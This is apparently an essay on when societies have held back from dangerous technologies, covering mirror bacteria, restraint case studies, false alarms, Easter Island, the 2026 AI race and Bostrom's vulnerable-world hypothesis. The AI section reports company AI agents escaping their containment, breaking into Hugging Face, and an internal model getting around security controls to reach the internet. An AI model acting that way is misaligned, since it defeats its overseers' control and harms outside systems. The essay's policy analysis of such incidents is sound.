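All known organisms build their proteins mainly from "left-handed" molecules and their DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants (National Academies, *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026). The viruses that normally kill bacteria might also be unable to attack it.

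*From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how George Church and Ed Regis had hoped mirror life would provide a separate industrial biology that natural germs could not infect. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). Nobody is known to be working on a mirror organism now.

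Holding back is easy now because experts think that building a mirror organism would take another 10 to 30 years. Mirror versions of single proteins are also a good substitute. They are promising as drugs because they can last longer in the body than ordinary proteins, and they cannot reproduce.

Scientists disagree about how far the restraint should extend. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome would make useful mirror proteins easier to produce, but it would also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists consider building one a red line. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that a line drawn just short of disaster would be a bad one, because even a small breach would put the world at risk.

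Official bodies have mostly given advice. A statement from a 2025 conference named after Asilomar opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. But The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* (February 2026) reports that the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that no moratorium had followed at once. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders. In 2026 a brief from the UN's scientific advisory board called for a global forum to define red lines.

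Detecting a breach might be difficult. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* cites a 2025 British government meeting that identified a need for new ways to screen for mirror organisms.

The danger of mirror bacteria is uncertain. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work on mirror bacteria. If he is right, the bacteria scientists are choosing not to make would be fairly harmless, but scientists lose little by not making them as long as they can keep using mirror molecules.

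### Looking for restraint systematically

Five well-known cases can't show how common restraint is. In an online comment, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas said he had a list of about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need investigation. His essay about the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. It also includes a bomb that Edward Teller proposed but nobody built, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

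Many of Maas's examples have little to do with caution. English investors left mechanized sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. He says early electric cars declined because people saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but a battery also held far less energy than a tank of petrol. Other projects ended because of cost, political infighting or an equally good alternative. Maas found only a few cases in which treaties, public pressure, a country's standing or concern about risk seems to have been decisive. He also warns against assuming in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

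The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The group looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of concerns such as harm to others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many possible cases, including CFCs and human genetic engineering, but only three that the group has investigated.

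One of the three is geoengineering, which could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. Another is nuclear power, which Italy banned and which American safety rules made about ten times as expensive to build. The third is deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. Drug companies did not do this for the first COVID-19 vaccines, although it might have made them available more than a month sooner.

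AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* credits much of this restraint to social norms, especially where enforceable rules back them up. Regulators also have a strong reason to refuse approval, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

The group mainly doubts whether the people who held back in its cases were really tempted. Faster vaccines could have been worth trillions of dollars to society, but a drug company would have earned only a small part of that. This kind of external benefit can make a decision-maker hold back too readily. In all three cases people may have died because of restraint, so restraint is not always a sign of good judgement.

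### What the record leaves out

Both collections probably miss most cases of restraint. A disaster leads to inquiries, lawsuits and books, whereas a cancelled project may leave only a file in an archive. If historians wrote about 80 percent of disasters and 10 percent of cancelled projects, ten disasters and ten cancelled projects would produce eight histories of disaster and one of restraint. Nobody knows the real percentages, but they are very unlikely to be equal.

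A disaster that killed everyone would leave no one to record it. Even if humanity had a 50 percent chance of destroying itself in the past eighty years, anyone alive today would find no extinction in the record, just as they would if the chance had been 1 percent. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in 2010 and argued that it makes people underestimate such risks.

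The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejected that argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). One reason to agree with him is that survival is evidence about the size of the risk. Survival was about twice as likely if the risk was 1 percent as if it was 50 percent, so it slightly favours the lower figure. But it provides little evidence for a risk of 1 percent over one of 5 percent, and a 5 percent chance of extinction would still be enormous.

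These two gaps in the record do not cancel out, because they distort different judgments. The missing cases of restraint make people look more reckless than they are. If Ćirković and his colleagues are right, the missing extinctions also make recklessness look less dangerous than it is.

### How many warnings were false?

A society that heeded every warning would give up many harmless things, so it matters how often warnings are wrong. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes of case studies, including one on leaded petrol. In every case in the first volume (2001), somebody gave an early warning and nobody acted on it. The editors also asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

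In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner found 88 cases that critics had described as excessive regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions. In about a third of the 88, the risk was real, and in another third the science was unsettled. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation and rules that reduced one risk but increased another.

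Swine flu was one of the four. In early 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and one of the soldiers died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the programme ended. The epidemic never came, and the vaccinations led to some deaths.

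Ford's decision was not obviously foolish. The flu epidemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $7 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented another epidemic like it, the money spent on the vaccine would have been justified at any probability of such an epidemic above about 2 percent, leaving aside side effects. One official adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but the head of the agency in charge thought distributing it would then take too long.

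The other false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, officials' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved caution about a technology, while Ford's programme was a decision to go ahead with one.

The count of four depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that Hansen and his co-workers had labelled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of causation. He thought this could explain why they found so few false alarms.

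The rule that a government must have acted also leaves out serious harm. Many British parents stopped vaccinating their children after a 1998 paper wrongly linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, but the case doesn't count because no regulator restricted the vaccine. The definition also treats a regulation as justified when the science is unsettled, and a ban may keep it unsettled by preventing the research that would show whether the technology was safe.

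Hansen and Tickner's evidence does not establish their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored. *Late lessons* chose most of its cases because the warnings were right, and the 88 alleged false alarms came mainly from a few critics of regulation. To compare the two kinds of mistake, someone would have to list warnings before anybody knew how they would turn out, and then follow them all.

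### Easter Island

The famous disaster on Easter Island may not have happened as people remember it. In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond called the island the clearest example of "a society that destroyed itself by overexploiting its own resources". By his account, a population of 15,000 or more cut down the island's forest, partly to move its giant statues, and then fell into famine, war and cannibalism before Europeans arrived in 1722.

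The forest did disappear, but later research has undermined most of the rest of the story. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo argued that rats that came with the first settlers ate the palm nuts and kept the trees from growing back. They also thought the population had never been much larger than the roughly 3,000 people Europeans found. In 2024 Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the island's rock gardens, where people grew sweet potatoes, and found far less farmland than a population of 15,000 would have needed.

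Ancient DNA is a more direct test. The survivors of a population crash are unusually closely related, and their descendants' genomes show it for many generations. J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. They found no sign of a severe crash in the 1600s and concluded that the population grew until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders carried off about a third of the islanders and smallpox killed many of the rest.

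Outsiders caused the well-documented collapse on Easter Island. The islanders badly damaged their environment but then found ways to live in it. The DNA evidence can't rule out a small decline there, and other societies may have ruined themselves.

### What made it possible to hold back

In the five well-known cases of restraint, few people had to give up anything they considered essential. American generals had nuclear weapons when they gave up biological ones, DuPont had other chemicals to sell besides CFCs, most parents could have their embryos tested instead of edited, and chemists can still use mirror molecules without creating mirror life. Berg and his colleagues had no substitute for their recombinant DNA experiments, but they had to wait only a short time.

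A substitute helps only if it satisfies the people who decide. Alcohol did not satisfy the makers of leaded petrol, and atomic bombs did not satisfy the Joint Chiefs. DuPont's change of mind is a hopeful example because the rules let it profit from the safer product.

Being able to detect breaches seems to matter more for maintaining restraint than for starting it. Nixon gave up germ weapons although he could not check on the Soviet Union, and nobody negotiated a test ban before the first hydrogen bomb test, although other countries could probably have detected a breach. Once bans were in place, illegal CFC-11 emissions fell within a few years of being discovered, while the Soviet germ weapons programme continued in secret.

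The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are a harder test, because many governments believed a bomb would protect them. Some of these governments also had a substitute. South Korea and Taiwan, for instance, relied on the United States for protection and gave up their programmes under American pressure. South Africa had no such protector and built six bombs, but dismantled them around 1990, when the threats it had built them against were fading.

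It is much harder to find a government that gave up a weapon it still considered decisive when a rival was free to build it and there was no substitute. Truman believed he was in that position in 1950, and he went ahead with developing the hydrogen bomb.

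## Does the AI race of 2026 fit the pattern?

The leading AI companies describe their position in 2026 much as Truman described his. Several of their leaders say the whole industry should slow down, but they keep building, partly because their rivals do. They could be in a collective trap like the one American leaders believed they faced in 1950, or they could be using their rivals as an excuse.

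### The September warnings

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a great leap towards AGI (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Three days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer.

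On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one.

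Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause the same day. He said the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

Four days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was the Hugging Face incident, which he thought every company should treat as its own. The other was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he said had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators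 whatever its rivals did, but the other two steps depended on other companies and governments.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him within a day. AI shares fell that week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's stock market listing, citing safety. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

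### What the governments did

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes matching accounts from the White House and the Chinese State Council. The two countries agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The channel may keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it does not slow AI development in either country.

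On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no legal duties but leaves room for laws later (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". The vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

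The accord does little to change a company's incentive to race, because a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but not a fine. Its main value may be in letting each company learn whether the others are complying, if the evaluators are independent and publish what they find. Each company would then have less reason to assume that the others are cheating.

No such arrangement exists between the two countries. Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety by October 2, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Amodei had suggested several agreements, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) ranks by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before a model's release, and the hardest would limit the speed of recursive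 self-improvement. Amodei compared this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent.

Bessent's argument that America could not stop while China went on does not address proposals like these, because a speed limit would let both countries continue more slowly. He would still have a good objection if nobody could check whether China was obeying the limit, and Amodei concedes that verification would be difficult.

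### Faster development, then a delay

On November 5, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate covers "well specified tasks", which a computer can grade (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that it was AI's help with the research.

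METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about some of this. They warned that Anthropic might have sped up less on messier work, or might have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic also supplied the data and redacted parts of the report, but it did not suppress METR's criticism that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

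METR compared two years, and most of the second had passed before Amodei published his essay, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic ignored its own call to slow down. But the finding makes the problem more urgent. If a company's models improve twice as fast, its safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each advance, unless AI speeds up their work too.

Anthropic announced its first delays on November 30. It had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for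 research on making later models more capable. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to go further than his company has. He proposes a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days that an agency could lengthen. States have led AI regulation in the United States so far, and he wants any federal law to let them be stricter in most areas. He also supports three bills aimed at restraining China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists them as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

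Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this was possible. He adds that a careful company in the lead can get others to adopt its practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this the Race to the Top, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

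### How much time would the delays buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put Anthropic's measures into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates of how much each waiting period would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
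|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These figures are very uncertain, and they assume that the waiting period applies throughout rapid self-improvement, which Anthropic has not promised. The six-week pretraining delay has even less effect in the model, pushing back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the real delay would be slightly longer.

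Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a six-week delay could erase half of a three-month lead for Anthropic and still barely change the date when somebody builds a dangerous system. That is a good reason for companies to delay together, because a company that delays alone gives up a lot for little benefit to the world.

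The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait inadequate. He calculates that if Anthropic is six model generations away from a system it cannot control, six waits would gain 84 days. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world has a duty to stop, whatever others do.

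Lifland would also stop, but only conditionally. His group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race.

Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Lifland expects it to need many years. In September Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By his own account, though, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is less than the time he hoped for. Getting that time would require China's agreement or export controls that lengthened the lead, and he has asked for both.

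Whether one company should stop alone depends on what its absence would change. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), supposed that quick development has about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic does it, and 60 percent if a rival does. If so, and if Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, staying in the race raises the chance of a good outcome from 60 to 70 percent, and stopping would be a mistake.

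But this leaves out Mowshowitz's objection that Anthropic's race to the top also drives its rivals to race towards superintelligence. If the added hurry lowered both of Dearnaley's figures by more than 10 points, the world would be safer without Anthropic in the race. Nobody has measured how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals or how much it hurries them. In the two-team race model, a leader that committed to complete safety could greatly lower the chance of disaster even though it lost, which gives Häggström some support.

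### Five explanations

A company that warns of catastrophe and keeps building might be doing so for any of several reasons. They predict different behaviour.

| Explanation | What developers would do if it were right |
|---|---|
| Collective trap | Accept longer delays when rivals must delay too, and lobby for rules that bind everyone |
| Deliberate trade-off | Keep building even without rivals, but delay when the added safety is worth more than the lost benefits |
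| Low estimate of the risk | See little reason to delay, whatever rivals do |
| Motivated reasoning | Hold the beliefs that justify continuing, and find new reasons when the old ones fail |
| Warnings for advantage | Warn when it is cheap or profitable, and quietly oppose rules that would cost them more |

None of these involves a wish for disaster, and nothing the developers have said suggests one. Lotz reports that some Anthropic employees now expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. But they expect the handover to be safe. Amodei has disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

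The best evidence for a trap is that Anthropic will wait 14 days by itself but wants a law that would make everybody wait 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that it cares what its rivals do. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' article that the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He adds that investors would punish a company for slowing down, however sincere its leaders were.

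The evidence has gaps, because companies risk little by proposing a law until Congress is about to pass it. It would be much stronger if the companies' lobbyists pressed for the longer wait, or if each company lengthened its own delays once the others had matched them. Altman also said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. If that is true, the companies could have done more already. Amodei, however, thinks some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's help.

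### Would they build without rivals?

A trap cannot be the whole explanation, because two of Amodei's three reasons for continuing have nothing to do with rivals. He believes that AI promises great benefits and that people can build it safely. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. For him, the project is at least partly a trade-off, and the gains would go to many people besides Anthropic's owners.

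On the developers' own estimates, however, that trade-off favours a much longer delay than six weeks. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if powerful AI would prevent all those deaths, waiting a year would save lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Hubinger puts the risk above 10 percent, and Amodei thinks that a year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

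The calculation counts only deaths and leaves out AI's other benefits. It also leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for waiting. Most importantly, it assumes that rivals wait too. Someone who accepts Hubinger's and Amodei's estimates and cares about everyone should therefore want a long delay for the whole industry, and should accept a short one only for some further reason, such as a trap. A company's owners might also prefer a short delay because they would collect a large share of the profits and bear a tiny share of the risk, as the makers of leaded petrol did.

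People who consider the risk small need no such reason. This explanation fits the American government better than the companies. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. An official who thinks the danger slight and losing to China catastrophic will sensibly refuse to pause. He should change his mind after a serious accident, but whether he would has not yet been tested.

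Hubinger and Pachocki work inside the companies and plainly do not think the risk is small. But an executive can believe the industry is dangerous and still think his own project is not. Amodei writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and he believes Anthropic tends to make good ones. If the leaders of several companies think this about their own companies, most of them are probably wrong.

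### Convenient beliefs

Motivated reasoning would be hard to detect from the outside, because a biased argument can have a true conclusion. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks small. He says Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, but in that passage he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind, and without such a test the promise does little to restrain anyone.

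On the other hand, Amodei has changed his mind in an inconvenient direction. In 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, he thought calls for a pause made little sense. Three years later, he called for a slowdown as his company prepared to sell shares to the public. If self-interest alone had shaped his beliefs, he would more likely have found a reason to wait until after the sale.

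OpenAI may be a clearer case. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that the company's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. This is more like managers overruling their engineers before the *Challenger* launch than like a trap, though competition may have made the warnings unwelcome.

Companies can also end up with convenient beliefs without anyone deceiving themselves. Coxon decided the race was too dangerous and left. If others who agree with him leave too, the people still building AI will increasingly be those who think building it is right. This sorting is incomplete, since Hubinger shares Coxon's fears and stayed, but it still makes agreement inside a company weak evidence that the company is right.

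### Warnings that pay

A company can profit from warning people about its own product, because the warning also advertises the product's power. Safety rules may keep out smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused him of hype and of trying to capture regulators. In September, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores wrote that technology companies have long said one thing while their lobbyists and trade associations do the opposite.

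Bores's charge is the easiest of these to check, because it can be compared with lobbying records and the texts of bills. If the companies' lobbyists weakened rules that their own leaders had called for, neither a trap nor a sincere fear of disaster would explain it.

The events of September do not fit the theory that the warnings were advertising. Share prices fell, and OpenAI put off its listing. The companies' sacrifices were modest, though. Basu reports that OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning is weak evidence of what the company's leaders believe, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

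Sceptics have a stronger case when they call the extinction warnings unproven. Hubinger described his figure as a personal view, and there is no record of past cases from which to calculate it. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and his fear that more capable agents could cause a catastrophe is a forecast. But this doesn't show that the danger is small, and people who gain from a warning may still be right.

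Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic's pretraining delay was "safety-washing", because the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a deception that blatant. Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a large sacrifice for a pretence. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's schedules could find out whether the company had been ready to start pretraining in November.

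## Would a flaw in human nature justify stronger safeguards?

Hawking went from inherited aggression to the idea of a world government in a single interview. The AI leaders who called for binding rules in 2026 wanted stronger safeguards too, but they mostly blamed competition. The argument from human nature has four premises:

1. People tend to take ruinous risks.
2. Powerful technology lets that tendency cause a catastrophe.
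3. Institutions can restrain the tendency.
4. They can do so without creating a comparable danger.

If all four are true, societies have good reason to strengthen the safeguards on transformative technologies, provided that preventing a catastrophe is worth ordinary burdens such as expense and delay.

The two developers in the collective trap did not want a disaster and judged the odds correctly, yet both went ahead. If powerful technologies put people in similar situations, safeguards could be justified even if nobody is prone to recklessness. The lack of evidence that people want to destroy themselves is therefore not an argument against safeguards.

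The case for safeguards is stronger when it starts from a trap than from a flaw in human nature. If people are reckless by nature, so are the legislators and inspectors who would restrain them, which makes it harder to believe that institutions can help. People in a trap can see that it is bad for them, so both developers would vote for the 5-unit fine on going ahead, which would raise each one's expected payoff from −2 to 0.

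### A court with an army

In *Why War?*, Freud and Einstein agreed that only a central authority could reliably end war. Einstein proposed that nations set up a body to make laws and settle every dispute between them. Each nation would have to give up part of its sovereignty by accepting the body's rulings and helping to enforce them. He warned that a court too weak to enforce its judgments would bend to outside pressure.

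Freud thought that law began when many weak people united against one strong one. Their union had to be permanent and ready to use force. He therefore set two requirements for a world authority: nations had to create it and give it enough power. The League of Nations, which governments founded after the First World War, met only the first. Freud thought its members were unlikely to hand over any power.

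Both men could have made this case without assuming that humans have a lust for destruction. Peaceful nations also have conflicts of interest, and an authority that settled them would work much like the fine on the two developers. If the lust for destruction were the main cause of war, the proposal would be less promising, because the authority's judges and soldiers would have it too.

Einstein expected a more powerful court to be more just because nobody could intimidate it, but nobody could correct such a court either. Freud observed in the same exchange that rulers write laws in their own favour and try to put themselves above the law, and he gave no reason why the rulers of a world authority would behave better.

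### Improving people instead

In *Unfit for the future*, a summary of their book of that name, the philosophers Savulescu and Persson (2012) doubted that institutions would be enough. They observed that it is easier to kill than to save a life, and that technology has widened the gap. They argued that human morality developed in groups of no more than about 150 people. It makes people feel guilty about harm they cause directly, but much less so about harm they fail to prevent or cause jointly with many others. People also care most about those close to them and the near future.

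Climate change exposes all these weaknesses, because each person's emissions imperceptibly harm strangers, many not yet born. A government could force people to cut emissions, but Savulescu and Persson thought voters with these biases would remove it at the next election.

Defenders of democracy sometimes reply with the jury theorem. If 10,001 people vote independently on a question with two answers, and each has a 51 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. Savulescu and Persson point out that the theorem also works in reverse. If a shared bias lowers each voter's chance to 49 percent, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time. Real voters follow the same news and parties, so they are not independent, and neither figure describes an election. But the example shows that adding voters cannot correct a bias they all share.

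Savulescu and Persson therefore wanted research into moral bioenhancement, which means using drugs, genetic selection or devices that act on the brain to make people more altruistic and fair. They saw it as a supplement to moral education, which they thought had achieved only modest success in more than two thousand years. They conceded it might never work.

Andersson argued in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work* that flawed people would have to design and run the enhancement, so any institution set up to improve people would share their defects. If it did not, Andersson argued, nobody would need the enhancement. Owen Schaefer replied in the comments that people may be fallible without being bad. They could make good decisions most of the time, occasionally fail catastrophically, and prepare for those failures while their judgment is good. He added that Andersson's objection would count equally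 against moral education, since parents and teachers are flawed too.

Schaefer's reply answers the claim that enhancement is impossible. A smoker who throws away his cigarettes in the morning is just as weak-willed as he will be when he wants one in the evening, but throwing them away may still keep him from smoking. The circularity objection defeats only the view that people are too corrupt to recognize or want any improvement, which Savulescu and Persson do not hold.

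The objection is stronger if enhancement is compulsory. In a 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu argued that safe moral enhancements should be obligatory, because the people who most needed them would be the least inclined to take them. If they were obligatory, a government would decide what counts as moral, and it might prefer obedience. Another commenter on Andersson's post suggested that enhancement could spread voluntarily if employers preferred enhanced police officers and teachers. But employers might also pay for enhancements that increase loyalty to the company rather than concern for strangers.

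The philosopher Agar (2013), in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, raised a more practical problem. He accepted that a treatment could in principle give people the outlook of a great environmentalist, but thought no pill was likely to improve moral judgment directly. A drug that strengthens only one part of moral thinking, such as empathy, may put it out of balance with the other parts and make people's judgment worse.

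Research on the hormone oxytocin supports his caution. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that it made people more trusting, but Carolyn Declerck and colleagues found no such effect overall in a larger replication in 2020. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2011 that oxytocin made people favour their own ethnic group, which would be the wrong result for a treatment meant to widen their sympathies. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, found that contributors had overestimated what was feasible and given too little attention to side effects.

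The philosopher John Harris objected that moral bioenhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) replied with an imaginary computer, the God Machine, that predicts people's decisions and blocks only the atrocious ones. They argued that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the restriction. They are right that the freedom to commit mass murder has no value. But the God Machine is a safeguard that doesn't make anyone more moral, and its safety would depend on who defined an atrocity.

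For now, Agar's objection defeats the case for using moral bioenhancement, but not the case for studying it. It does not weaken the case for other safeguards, which can be adopted without waiting for a drug that may never exist.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

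As an example of a black ball, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. It also could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world.

He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global cooperation problems, and people's motives vary widely, so that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop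 in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom describes four ways in which this could happen:

| What goes wrong | His example | Motive it requires | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Homemade nuclear bombs | A few people want destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by attacking | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Fear of a rival, or hope of gain | Global governance |
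| Many small harms add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Ordinary self-interest | Global governance and national laws |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | None, only a mistake | Caution by everyone able to try it |

Only the homemade-bomb scenario depends on anyone wanting destruction, and one such person in a million would be enough. The hypothesis therefore assumes very little about human nature, only that people vary and that most of them respond to incentives.

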